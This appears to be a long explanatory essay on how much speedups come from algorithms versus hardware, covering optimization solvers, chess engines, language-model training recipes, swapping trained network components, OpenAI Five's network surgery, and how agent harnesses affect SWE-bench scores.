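Linear programming finds the best values for many quantities under constraints on their weighted sums. For example, it can find the cheapest production plan that fills every order. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks, which makes the problems much harder to solve.

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared commercial solvers from the start and end of that period, using the fastest solver of each generation for each problem. They concluded that hardware had become about 20 times faster, and that algorithms had become about 9 times faster for linear problems and 50 times faster for mixed-integer problems. The combined speedup was therefore about 180 times for linear problems and 1,000 times for mixed-integer problems.

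Koch and colleagues calculated the total speedups by multiplying the gains from algorithms by the gains from hardware. They measured the algorithm gains only on a modern computer and took the hardware factor from two small side tests. In the first, they ran an old solver on 33 linear problems on a Pentium III and on the modern machine, which was 21 times faster on average and between 16 and 47 times faster on individual problems. The second used 16 network-flow problems and gave a factor of 20, which fell by half when the modern processor was busy with other work. Neither test included a mixed-integer problem, so the total of 1,000 depends on the assumption that the hardware factor also applies to such problems.

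They did time nine mixed-integer problems directly, with old solvers on the Pentium III and new solvers on the modern machine. The speedups ranged from 33 to 43,725, with a median of 209 and a geometric mean (the usual average for ratios) of about 570. Nine selected problems cannot confirm or refute an average speedup of 1,000, but they show that the speedup on a particular problem can be far from that average.

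Koch and colleagues could not test new solvers on the old machine because no current versions run on 32-bit computers of that age. This affects how to divide the credit between algorithms and hardware. The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores at once, while the old ones mostly used one, so the algorithms' factor of 50 includes gains that a single-core Pentium III could not have delivered. The hardware factor of 20, meanwhile, leaves out features that only programs written for the new machine can use, such as more cores and more than four gigabytes of memory. Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors (GPUs) at all as of 2020, so adding one would not have made those solvers faster. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, a survey of the field, now lists GPU acceleration among the newer techniques.

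Better algorithms can also reduce the benefit of newer hardware. A mixed-integer solver splits a hard problem into a tree of smaller ones, and extra cores help by working on several branches at once. Most algorithmic advances make the tree smaller, which leaves less work to divide among the cores. Old solvers solved 2 of the 339 test problems without branching, and new solvers solved 25 that way. Koch and colleagues describe current hardware and algorithm development as to some extent "non-synergistic", which they say was not so in the past.

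The speedup factors also omit the largest gain. Of the 240 problems in a standard 2017 collection, the old solvers failed on 149 even with 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for the same problems. Any speedup calculated from these results depends on how much time is assigned to a failure. If a failure counts as the full time limit, the new solvers are 37 times faster with a one-hour limit and 335 times faster with a 24-hour limit. Heavier penalties raise the figure above 8,000. Koch and colleagues therefore report solved and unsolved problems separately.

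A faster computer would have helped the old solvers only a little. Raising their time limit from two hours to 24, which is equivalent to using a machine twelve times as fast, let them solve only 14 more problems. The SAT test showed the same effect. Speed helps a program with problems it can already nearly solve, and a better algorithm changes which problems those are.

Memory affected whether a method could run more than how fast it ran. For one very large linear problem published in 2008, the only suitable method needed about 256 gigabytes of memory. In 2009, a solver that kept part of its data on disk finished the problem in 139 days. Later software took 16.5 hours on a machine with two terabytes of memory, using a tenth of that memory. Once a problem fits in memory, adding more may make almost no difference. When Fichte and colleagues raised the memory limit for some SAT solvers from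 512 megabytes to one gigabyte, the results hardly changed.

### The factor of 43 million

Sotala supports the case for algorithm upgrades with a much larger number. According to *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, a production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003. The report attributes this 43-million-fold speedup to processors that were 1,000 times faster and algorithms that were 43,000 times faster. It credits the example to the mathematician Martin Grötschel.

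The numbers match a test by Robert Bixby, a founder of the company behind the solver CPLEX. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes running the first version of CPLEX, from 1988, on a planning problem with 1,584,000 variables. It took 29.8 days. The 2003 version took 59.1 seconds on the same Pentium 4 computer, about 43,500 times faster. Multiplying 29.8 days by the hardware factor of 1,000 gives about 82 years. The two sets of numbers are very likely connected, because the slides for a 2012 lecture course, *Mathematics of Infrastructure Planning (ADM III)* (Borndörer and Grötschel, 2012), acknowledge drawing on Bixby's information and slides.

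It appears that nobody timed the problem on a 1988 machine, and it might not have been possible. Koch and colleagues mention that in 1999 a computer with 512 megabytes of memory could just handle a linear problem with 1.7 million variables, and an ordinary 1988 computer had far less memory. The 43,000-fold gain was measured on only one problem. Over a whole set of test problems, Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, found an average 3,300-fold gain from algorithms between 1988 and 2004, about a thirteenth as much. Bixby estimated a 1,600-fold gain from machines and multiplied the two to get about 5.3 million.

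Even the lower figure supports Sotala's point that algorithms can contribute more than hardware, but it doesn't show that algorithms improve at a steady rate. *Linear Programming A Historical View* (Bixby, 2022) reports no significant progress in linear programming algorithms from 2004 until about 2015, followed by a roughly threefold gain on large problems.

Bixby's 2015 slides also compare a then-current mixed-integer solver on a 1991 machine with a 1991 solver on a then-current machine. The new solver on the old machine comes out ahead by a factor of about 400. The slides report no run on a 1991 machine, so the figure presumably comes from dividing the estimated gain from algorithms by the estimated gain from hardware. That calculation assumes the new solver would keep its whole lead on the old computer, which MapleSat19 did not do.

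### Chess engines

Chess programs, or engines, allow a different kind of measurement, because two of them can play each other. Players' strength is usually expressed in Elo points. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Players with equal Elo ratings are each expected to score 50 percent. A player with a 200-point lead is expected to score 76 percent, and one with a 400-point lead 91 percent. The expected score depends only on the difference in ratings, so gains in Elo add, while gains in speed multiply.

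*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a 2021 post, compares version 3 (2013) and version 13 (2021) of Stockfish, a leading free chess engine. Version 3 needed about 32 times as much computation (uncertainty range 30 to 35) to play as well as version 13, so version 13 had a compute-equivalent gain of about 32. Over the same eight years, the best desktop processor for under $1,000 became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Giving version 3 eight times the computation closed 189 points of the rating gap between the two versions.

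Hardware's share of the gap depends on how wide one takes the gap to be. An independent rating list put the versions 379 points apart, which makes the share 50 percent. The Stockfish team's own tests of new versions against old ones gave 631 points and a share of 30 percent, but the post argues that such tests inflate the difference. The post's measurements also suggest a third estimate. Eight times the computation is three doublings, worth about 63 points each. Version 3 drew level after five doublings, so at a constant 63 points each the gap would be about 315 points and hardware's share 60 percent. Hardware and software each seem to have contributed a large part.

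The post varied the engines' thinking time instead of using an actual 2013 computer. All the games were fast, at 30 seconds or less. In an attempt to go back further, Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games, which shows only that the gap was very wide. Compatibility was a problem here too, because the 1997 version of Fritz, the first choice for the test, used a private interface for which no converter was available.

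Memory made little difference in chess. The post includes no memory tests of its own, but estimates from other people's tests that more RAM adds a few Elo points to Stockfish. Endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left, seem to add about 50 points, although the seven-piece tables take up 140 terabytes. Both figures are for an engine that already has enough memory to run well.

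An earlier experiment, *Measuring hardware overhang*, simulated running a new program on an old machine, again by limiting computation. It found that Stockfish 8 would have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that actually beat Kasparov in 1997, used 480 special chess chips. But the modern program's advantage shrank on even slower machines, where no algorithm can do very much. The experiment left RAM unchanged, which may be unrealistic for the oldest computers.

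### The limits for learned systems

In most of these tests, people had written the algorithm directly, so upgrading it meant installing a new program, which then ran in less time on a faster chip. Stockfish 13 is a partial exception because it uses a small neural network to help evaluate positions. A learned system uses computation first to train the model and then to run it. A faster chip does not make a finished model more capable, but more computation during training can. The benefit depends on the training algorithm and the data, and none of the tests described here varied either.

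Learned systems may also depend more heavily on particular hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* includes Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network. Such engines can beat conventional ones on modern machines, but Leela lost more strength on old processors, especially without a GPU. It needed roughly twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach about 3,000 Elo. An old machine may be unable to run a large network at all, and then the combination of old processor and new algorithm has no score.

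The measure of success would also have to change. A SAT solver's answer is right or wrong, and a better solver finds the right one sooner. A better language model may do tasks that the older one cannot do in any amount of time, like the planning problems that the old solvers could not solve, and there is no speedup factor for those tasks. To run a crossed test on learned systems, researchers would need to train models with old and new methods, at old and new amounts of computation, and compare what the models can do.

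## Replacing training methods and pieces of a trained network

Upgrading the algorithms of a learned system usually means changing its training recipe, which covers the network's design, the rule that adjusts the weights, the training data, and the split of the computing budget between a larger network and more data. Because a better recipe helps only new models, engineers have also tried to upgrade existing ones by replacing some of their weights, but this works well only under certain conditions.

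### Gains from single changes to the recipe

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how fast training recipes improved between 2012 and 2023. Using more than 200 test results from language models, it found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 14 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites this estimate as a total gain in efficiency of about 22,000 times over the period. It tested the estimate by trying to find the changes behind the gain.

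The unit for such comparisons is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that an old recipe A reaches some level of performance with an amount of computation C, and that a new recipe B reaches the same level with less. The compute-equivalent gain of B over A is the number f(C) for which

performance of A with C = performance of B with C / f(C)

If f(C) is 10, B needs a tenth of the computation that A does. The gain is a function of C because it may be larger for big training runs than for small ones. It may not exist above some level of performance, if no amount of computation would take A past that level.

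Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations of a small, 3.6-million-weight Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, tried several sizes of training step, and measured the computation needed to reach a fixed loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
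|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each operation | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm (a simpler normalization) | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Two earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

None of the changes to normalization, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, position encoding or the activation function doubled efficiency. Normalization keeps the numbers passing through the network within a workable range. The optimizer is the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights, and the learning-rate schedule sets how large those changes are at each stage of training. Position encoding marks the order of the words, and the activation function determines how strongly each unit responds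 to its input.

Together, the changes improved efficiency less than the separate figures suggest. The researchers built a "Retro" Transformer with the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule. The modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 3.55. It was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one piece at a time, compared with 21.7 by multiplication.

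These two shortfalls are largely the same, because the prediction of 21.7 already includes the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. The discrepancy therefore comes from the four later changes. Its size also depends on how the gains are measured. The gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. In individual training runs, which are closer to how the ablations worked, the modern Transformer is 2.7 times ahead of the Retro one and 5.9 times ahead of the LSTM. By that measure, multiplying the four gains overstates their joint effect by only about 30 percent.

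Gundlach and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the recipe to a car. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the parts around it don't match. An ablation likewise puts an old component into a modern recipe, which exaggerates how much the newer component contributed.

The same mismatch makes new components look worse than they are when they are tested in an old recipe. Suppose that reverting either of two components doubles the computation needed, and that reverting both triples it. Adding either component to the old recipe then makes it 1.5 times as efficient, and adding the other as well doubles its efficiency from there. A developer who tests each component separately in the old recipe will expect the pair to make it 2.25 times as efficient, when the true figure is 3. Some components may even look useless on their own. The Adam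 optimizer, for example, saves computation for Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

### Gains that grow with the computing budget

Gundlach and colleagues came close to running a crossed test of a learned system by training Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, from about 1.6 million weights to 29 million for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. For each type of network, the loss followed the curve

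loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

The constant 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent a, which sets how quickly more computation reduces the rest, was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives a compute-equivalent gain proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's computation. The Transformer's gain therefore nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. It was 7.9 at the highest loss compared and 29 at a lower loss that takes an LSTM about 100 times as much computation to reach.

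The Retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so the later changes bring nearly the same gain at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat this gain as independent of scale. Taken literally, the small difference in exponents would still multiply the gain by about 1.8 if the budget grew a millionfold.

The value of changing how developers divide computation between network size and training text also depends on scale. According to an influential 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues, most of any extra computation should go into a larger network. With 100 times the computation, a developer would train a network about 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, a study known as Chinchilla found that size and text should grow about equally, so each would increase roughly tenfold. Once the budget is large, the gain from switching to the newer advice grows with the budget. Gundlach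 and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas without training any models, and they don't know how many developers had followed the older advice.

They then extended the curves to the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the new division of the budget for 3.7, and the scale-independent changes for 2.6. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained if the true gain was 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the factor of 3,360.

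The value of an algorithm therefore depends on the processors available. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10^16 operations, all the algorithmic progress of the period might be worth a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to ten years of hardware progress. The same algorithms are worth a factor of thousands in a 2023 training run. More processors thus raise the value of algorithms invented years earlier, much as new machines did for new SAT solvers. A developer who can't expect more processors gets little of that benefit and may not even discover it, because a training method that excels at large scale can look ordinary in a small test.

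Steady measured progress in algorithms may also reflect growth in training computation. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers trained with increasing computation but otherwise unchanged methods. The series' efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by about 63 percent a year, but it shows no progress relative to a simpler Transformer trained with the same computation, because it is always twice as efficient.

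The extrapolation is the weak point. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per weight for each piece of training text), the largest Transformer in the experiment took about 2 × 10^17 operations to train, and the 2023 budget is about 60,000 times larger. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25 percent in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves stay where they were measured at 10^16 operations. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which draws on the same research, cites a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure. But in both versions, the changes independent of scale contribute only about 2.6, so the finding that single improvements were small is firmer than any estimate of the total, although better tuning could narrow the gap between Transformers and LSTMs.

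The experiments also left out training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress might be better data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a test of recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 on datasets from the same era. The result, on what it calls a naive reading, means that better data mattered much more than all the work on models between 2019 and 2024. If so, training data is one of the most valuable components to upgrade, though the classic texts on digital minds hardly discuss it.

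*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that an AI improving itself on a fixed set of processors would make slow progress. Developers may have found algorithms that favor large scale because they were looking for ways to use their growing budgets. With a fixed budget, they might look for algorithms that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that scale dependence can support an argument for or against rapid self-improvement through software, depending on one's other assumptions. The historical record comes from a period of fast-growing budgets, so it can't show what human or AI researchers would find without that growth.

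### Why the layers of a network do not fit other networks

A trained network consists of layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into another list for the next layer. Replacing layer 12 of an old model with layer 12 of a better one normally fails, even if the lists have the same length, because the number at a given position can represent different things in the two models.

Two layers can have the same shape without having a common interface. For example, two networks can compute exactly the same thing with the units of one layer in a different order. The third unit's output might indicate that a word is a verb in the first network, while the seventh unit's does in the second. Each network works because the weights of its next layer match its own order. If an engineer swaps only that layer between the networks, the next layer receives the right information in the wrong places. Networks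 that started training from different random weights differ in this way and in more complicated ones, since they may divide the information among their units differently.

Engineers get around this by keeping most of a network fixed and training an extra piece to fit it. An adapter is a small module that they insert between the layers of a finished model. In the simplest design that Salatiello describes, the adapter adds its own output to that of an existing layer:

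new output = old layer's output + adapter's output

Training an adapter changes only the adapter's weights, so removing it restores the original model exactly. One model can have different adapters for different jobs. But an adapter depends on the activations of the model it was trained with, so it generally will not work in another.

Merging combines whole models by averaging their weights. It can work when the models began as copies of one model and have not changed much since, because their units still correspond. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on mathematics, programming, tool use and safety, and then averaged the copies. The starting model scored an average of 31.3 points across seven categories of tests. The merged model scored 36.9 when the copies were trained lightly, but only 6.5 when the training included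 a long phase on large specialized datasets.

### Separately trained experts

Separately trained experts are larger pieces that can be swapped. In a mixture-of-experts network, some layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router selects which of them process each piece of text. Developers normally train all the experts together. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained them separately so that organizations could contribute to a model without sharing their data.

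Each organization starts from the same public model, places a new expert beside the model's own block, and trains only that expert and its entry in the router. The other weights stay frozen and serve as the interface, because every expert learns to work with them. The experts are then combined into one network.

With the public expert and seven specialized ones, the combined model averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. In a smaller test with four experts, the average rose from 36.9 to 47.8. Experts that had not trained beside the frozen block averaged only 38.8 when combined, so the pieces were exchangeable because of how the researchers had trained them. A network trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Experts are also easy to remove. Without the news expert, the model became worse at writing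 news but did about as well on unrelated tasks.

The method needed changes for post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. When Morrison and colleagues kept all the shared layers frozen, their tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool-use tests, no better than an untrained one. Tool use requires new symbols in the text, which the frozen input and output layers could not learn. Unfreezing those layers raised the score to 46.4. The researchers therefore let more of the shared layers change at each stage and averaged the different versions at the end.

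Replacing an old programming expert with a better one raised the combined model's programming score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category fell by more than half a point. An upgraded mathematics expert raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 56.2, again with almost no effect on other categories. Apart from the new expert, only the router needed retraining. This is some of the clearest evidence that developers can upgrade part of a trained network and leave the rest alone.

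The results are more mixed for adding experts than for replacing them. The model's chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7 as Morrison and colleagues added the four experts, although they write that their method causes no degradation in existing domains. Most of the drop came with the first two experts. Full retraining on all the data also lowered the chat score, but only to 43.2. The retrained model scored higher overall (50.5 against 49.1) and much higher at programming (59.6 against 49.9).

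The modular method saves a lot of training. If adding a domain means retraining on all the earlier ones too, reaching ten domains takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of training, compared with ten units when each expert trains once. But with each added expert, the model grows and takes more computing resources to run. FlexOlmo has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them at a time, whereas the public model has 7 billion. Using fewer experts at a time saves computation, but in Morrison and colleagues' model, cutting the number from five to two reduced the mathematics score from 56.2 to 23.4.

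The experts also depend on the base model they were all trained from. Upgrading it requires retraining every expert, so the most important component is the hardest to replace.

### Moving fine-tuning to a new base model

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished base model to particular uses. When a developer releases a new base, everyone who fine-tuned the old one has to decide whether to repeat the work. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried a shortcut that involves no training. They subtracted the old base's weights from those of its fine-tuned version, which leaves a list of the changes that fine-tuning made. They then added these changes to the new base:

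new model ≈ new base + (old fine-tuned model − old base)

They tested this on the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1, Meta's open models. They also moved the newer fine-tuning back to the older base, so the results test two learned components, the base and the fine-tuning, in every combination. The table gives the percentage scores.

| Test | Both old | New base only | New fine-tuning only | Both new |
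|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.8 | 29.9 | 44.7 | 50.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.1 | 79.8 | 82.8 | 86.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.9 | 65.1 | 70.0 | 72.9 |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.4 | 82.9 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 31.5 | 32.6 | 25.9 | 31.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 76.6 | 83.3 | 76.6 | 80.5 |

All four combinations work, even though nobody designed the weights to be exchangeable. Without any fine-tuning, the new base scored only 36.4 on following instructions. With the old fine-tuning it scored 83.3, more than with its own. But replacing only the base brought little improvement on most tests. On the MATH problems, the new base added 1.1 points and the new fine-tuning added 15.9. Together they added 21.5, which is 4.5 more than the sum of the separate gains. This interaction is positive on five of the six tests,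 as one would expect if fine-tuning works best on the base for which Meta produced it. Some of the differences are small enough to be noise.

Changes from fine-tuning transfer only between similar base models. Lin and colleagues took five snapshots from the training of OLMo 2, fine-tuned each on mathematics, and transferred the resulting changes between them. The last snapshot scored 65.5 on school mathematics before any fine-tuning. Adding the changes from the snapshot just before it raised the score to 77.1, slightly above the 75.5 from fine-tuning the last snapshot directly. Adding the changes from the second snapshot instead lowered the score to 17.3. The mixture of training data changed between the third and fourth snapshots, and most transfers across that switch either did not help or did harm.

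Starting from the transferred changes can still save work. The snapshot that had dropped to 17.3 reached 78.7 after further fine-tuning, higher than with direct fine-tuning alone. Lin and colleagues also passed the accumulated changes from each snapshot to the next, fine-tuning each time. This beat starting afresh by 6.6 points on the third snapshot, but by only 1.6 on the fourth and 1.9 on the fifth.

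Fine-tuning is harder to transfer to a new base model with a different design, because the two sets of weights no longer match one to one. A major new release may well cause this problem by changing the number of layers. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025), which also transfers fine-tuning without retraining, suggests removing layers from the deeper model or repeating the last block of the shallower one until both have the same number of layers.

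### OpenAI Five: ten months of surgery

OpenAI trained a single network from June 2018 to April 2019 while repeatedly changing its design. The network controlled OpenAI Five, an agent for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players fight for control of a map. It learned mainly by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes changes to the network, its inputs and the game itself. The team wanted the agent to use more of the game's items and actions, and the game's publisher released new versions with different rules. Training from scratch after every change would have taken too long, so the engineers altered the existing network and continued training it, a process they called surgery.

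The engineers wanted the altered agent to play exactly as well as before. To enlarge a layer, for example, they gave each new unit random incoming weights but set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new units had no effect on the rest of the network at first and training could gradually make use of them. Random outgoing weights would have sent noise through the network and destroyed what it had learned. In August 2018 the engineers doubled the size of the network's main layer, increasing the total from about 44 million weights to 157 million.

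OpenAI performed more than twenty successful surgeries on its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, and many other attempts failed. Eight days before the agent played the world champions, a team called OG, OpenAI moved it to a new version of the game. The agent won the match 2–0 on April 13, 2019.

The team then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. This took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day). OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days by the time of the match. Rerun won more than 98 percent of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training it. The older agent had stopped improving at a lower level, even though each surgery had preserved its skill, and Berner and colleagues did not establish why.

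Rerun's design came from ten months of experiments with OpenAI Five, so it could not have replaced that earlier work. Restarting training after each of twenty changes, at two months per run, would have taken 40 months and about 3,000 petaflop/s-days. Surgery followed by one rebuild used about 920 petaflop/s-days. Berner and colleagues call the comparison naive, since a team that had to restart every time would have made fewer changes.

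Whether to rebuild a network or keep modifying it depends on how soon the design will change again. OpenAI's team made a major change about every two weeks, so the design would have changed several times during a two-month rebuild. Once the design was stable, a rebuild used about a fifth as much computation as the original training and produced a stronger agent. Morrison and colleagues' modular model was only 1.4 points behind the fully retrained one, but they measured that gap after a single build and did not test whether it would widen over twenty rounds of upgrades. A developer, or an AI that upgrades itself, may need to reserve enough computation for an occasional rebuild, because the network could stop improving even if each change succeeds.

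## Changing the model or the software around it

The harness and the model exchange text, so a developer can swap in a newer model or rewrite the harness without retraining anything. Much of the evidence on how such changes affect performance comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and requests, called issues, from open-source Python projects. An agent solves an issue if its changes pass the project's tests, which it can't see. The Lite version has 300 issues, and the Verified version has 500 that people have checked.

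### One model in five harnesses

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source harnesses, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. The best harness solved 147 issues, and the others solved between 102 and 119. All five solved the same 52 issues, and at least one solved 184. The best harness therefore missed 37 issues that the same model solved in another harness.

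Hao and colleagues conclude that many apparent limitations of the model are really limitations of the harness, and they therefore argue for having agents write harnesses. But the five harnesses' results overlapped far more than they would have if success in one were unrelated to success in another. In that case, only two to four issues would have been solved by all five harnesses, and more than 270 by at least one. The model's ability and the difficulty of the issues still determined most outcomes, and no harness solved 116 of the issues.

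Luck also inflates the total of 184. Language models choose words partly at random, so an agent may solve an issue on one run and fail on the next. Five runs of a single harness would together solve more issues than any one run. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this effect by running seven models in three harnesses and then repeating the runs unchanged. Changing the harness altered about as many outcomes as repeating a run did. Where the data could put an upper limit on the difference in pass rates between two harnesses, the limit was 2 to 5 points. The total is therefore a generous estimate of what a better harness could achieve with GPT-4o. To reach 184, an agent that ran all five harnesses would also have to recognize the correct answer without seeing the tests.

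Some harness faults are simple to fix. Hao and colleagues found that agents often committed their changes to version control before submitting them, as a programmer would. The harness collected only uncommitted changes, so it submitted an empty file. Adding a check before submission could raise the pass rate by more than 2 percent.

A harness can make a larger difference when the model has a small context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited the window to 20,480 tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared two versions of one harness on 169 SWE-bench issues. The first version kept the full conversation, while the second shortened old tool results as the window filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second version solved 72 issues, compared with 43 for the first. The same change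 also helped three other models without any adjustment.

The value of a harness component can depend on the model. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran ablations on a small harness for medical work, with scores between 0 and 1. Without summaries of older history, Qwen3.6-35B's score on browser tasks fell from 0.44 to 0.05, because the history outgrew the model's input limit in 67 of 72 runs. Removing the planning tool made no difference to Qwen's score on those tasks but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 0.18. GPT-OSS had been using the plan to keep working, and without it the median run shrank from 176.5 turns to 63.

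### Models trained for one harness

The dependence can be much stronger if developers train a model on records of work in a particular harness. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, built software that translates between a harness and a model, to run open models in harnesses designed for other models. They tested two base models and four fine-tuned versions on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the percentage of issues solved.

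| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-32B, base* | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| *Qwen3-30B, base* | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The fine-tuned models SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on work done in the OpenHands harness. Nebius scores 49.7 percent in OpenHands but 20.4 percent in the minimal mini-swe-agent harness, and its lead over its base model shrinks from 24.5 points to 6.4. Scores in the best and worst harnesses differ by 14 and 21 points for the two base models, and by 28 to 44 points for the fine-tuned models.

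Thangarajah and colleagues infer that fine-tuning causes the divergence, but the pattern is less uniform than that suggests. SWE-Lego gained 29.6 points over its base model in mini-swe-agent and 23.6 in OpenHands. How base and fine-tuned models compare also depends on whether the gap between harnesses is measured in points or as a ratio. Base Qwen3-32B solves 3.6 times as many issues in its best harness as in its worst, a higher ratio than any fine-tuned model except SWE-Lego.

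Part of the table can illustrate how to compute an interaction. Suppose a developer starts with the base Qwen3-30B in mini-swe-agent and considers two upgrades, the Nebius model and the OpenHands harness.

| | mini-swe-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.0 | 25.2 |
| Nebius model | 20.4 | 49.7 |

The new model alone adds 6.4 points and the new harness alone adds 11.2. If the two gains simply added up, the complete upgrade would score 14.0 + 6.4 + 11.2 = 31.6. The actual score is 49.7. The interaction is the difference, which is also the model's gain in the new harness minus its gain in the old one:

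interaction = (49.7 − 25.2) − (20.4 − 14.0) = 24.5 − 6.4 = 18.1 points

More than half of the total improvement of 35.7 points comes from the interaction between the two changes. The interaction is also positive when measured as a ratio, since the new model multiplies the score by 1.97 in OpenHands and by 1.46 in mini-swe-agent. Chance is unlikely to explain the interaction, because with 500 issues per cell its standard error is below 4 points. Different test conditions might explain some of it, since others reported both OpenHands scores. With Claude Code in place of OpenHands, all four scores come from Thangarajah and colleagues' own runs, and the interaction is 12.8 points.

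Training can make a model dependent on a particular harness because the training material is a set of transcripts recorded in that harness. An existing model uses the harness to work on software issues, and the developers typically keep the successful runs. The new model then learns to predict each action from the text before it, which includes the harness's tool names, its request format and how it divides up the work. The new model learns these conventions along with the skill of fixing bugs, and nothing in the transcripts separates the two.

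In the clearest failure, SWE-Lego scored only 8.4 percent in OpenCode because OpenCode could not parse the format of its tool requests, and most runs contained no valid action. Two other models failed completely in Claude Code until the researchers adjusted their context length. A model's habits can also conflict with the harness without stopping the agent. When Wang and colleagues required models to search for a tool and then call it through a general command, the models found the right tool but called it directly by name. The harness rejected such calls in 95 of 96 Qwen runs on clinical calculations. Qwen's score did not change, but it used three times as many tokens.

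Thangarajah and colleagues think that the main mismatch is in planning, including how finely a harness divides a task and when the agent is supposed to stop exploring and start editing. Asking two of the fine-tuned models to write a plan before starting raised their scores by only about 2 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. Plans from stronger models helped much more, but they may also have contained better ideas about the bug. In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 576 successful runs in Claude Code, each with a written plan, and it improved in other harnesses too. Varied training data is not enough by itself. Nex-N1 was trained on transcripts in many formats, and it did as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands but lost most of its advantage in mini-swe-agent.

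### A general agent in three environments

Harness designers also have to choose between instructions that work for any task and control logic for one kind of task. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested both with an agent based on OpenAI's Codex. The agent used the same code and tools for puzzle games whose rules it had to discover (ARC-AGI-3), mazes (AGI Maze) and practical command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1).

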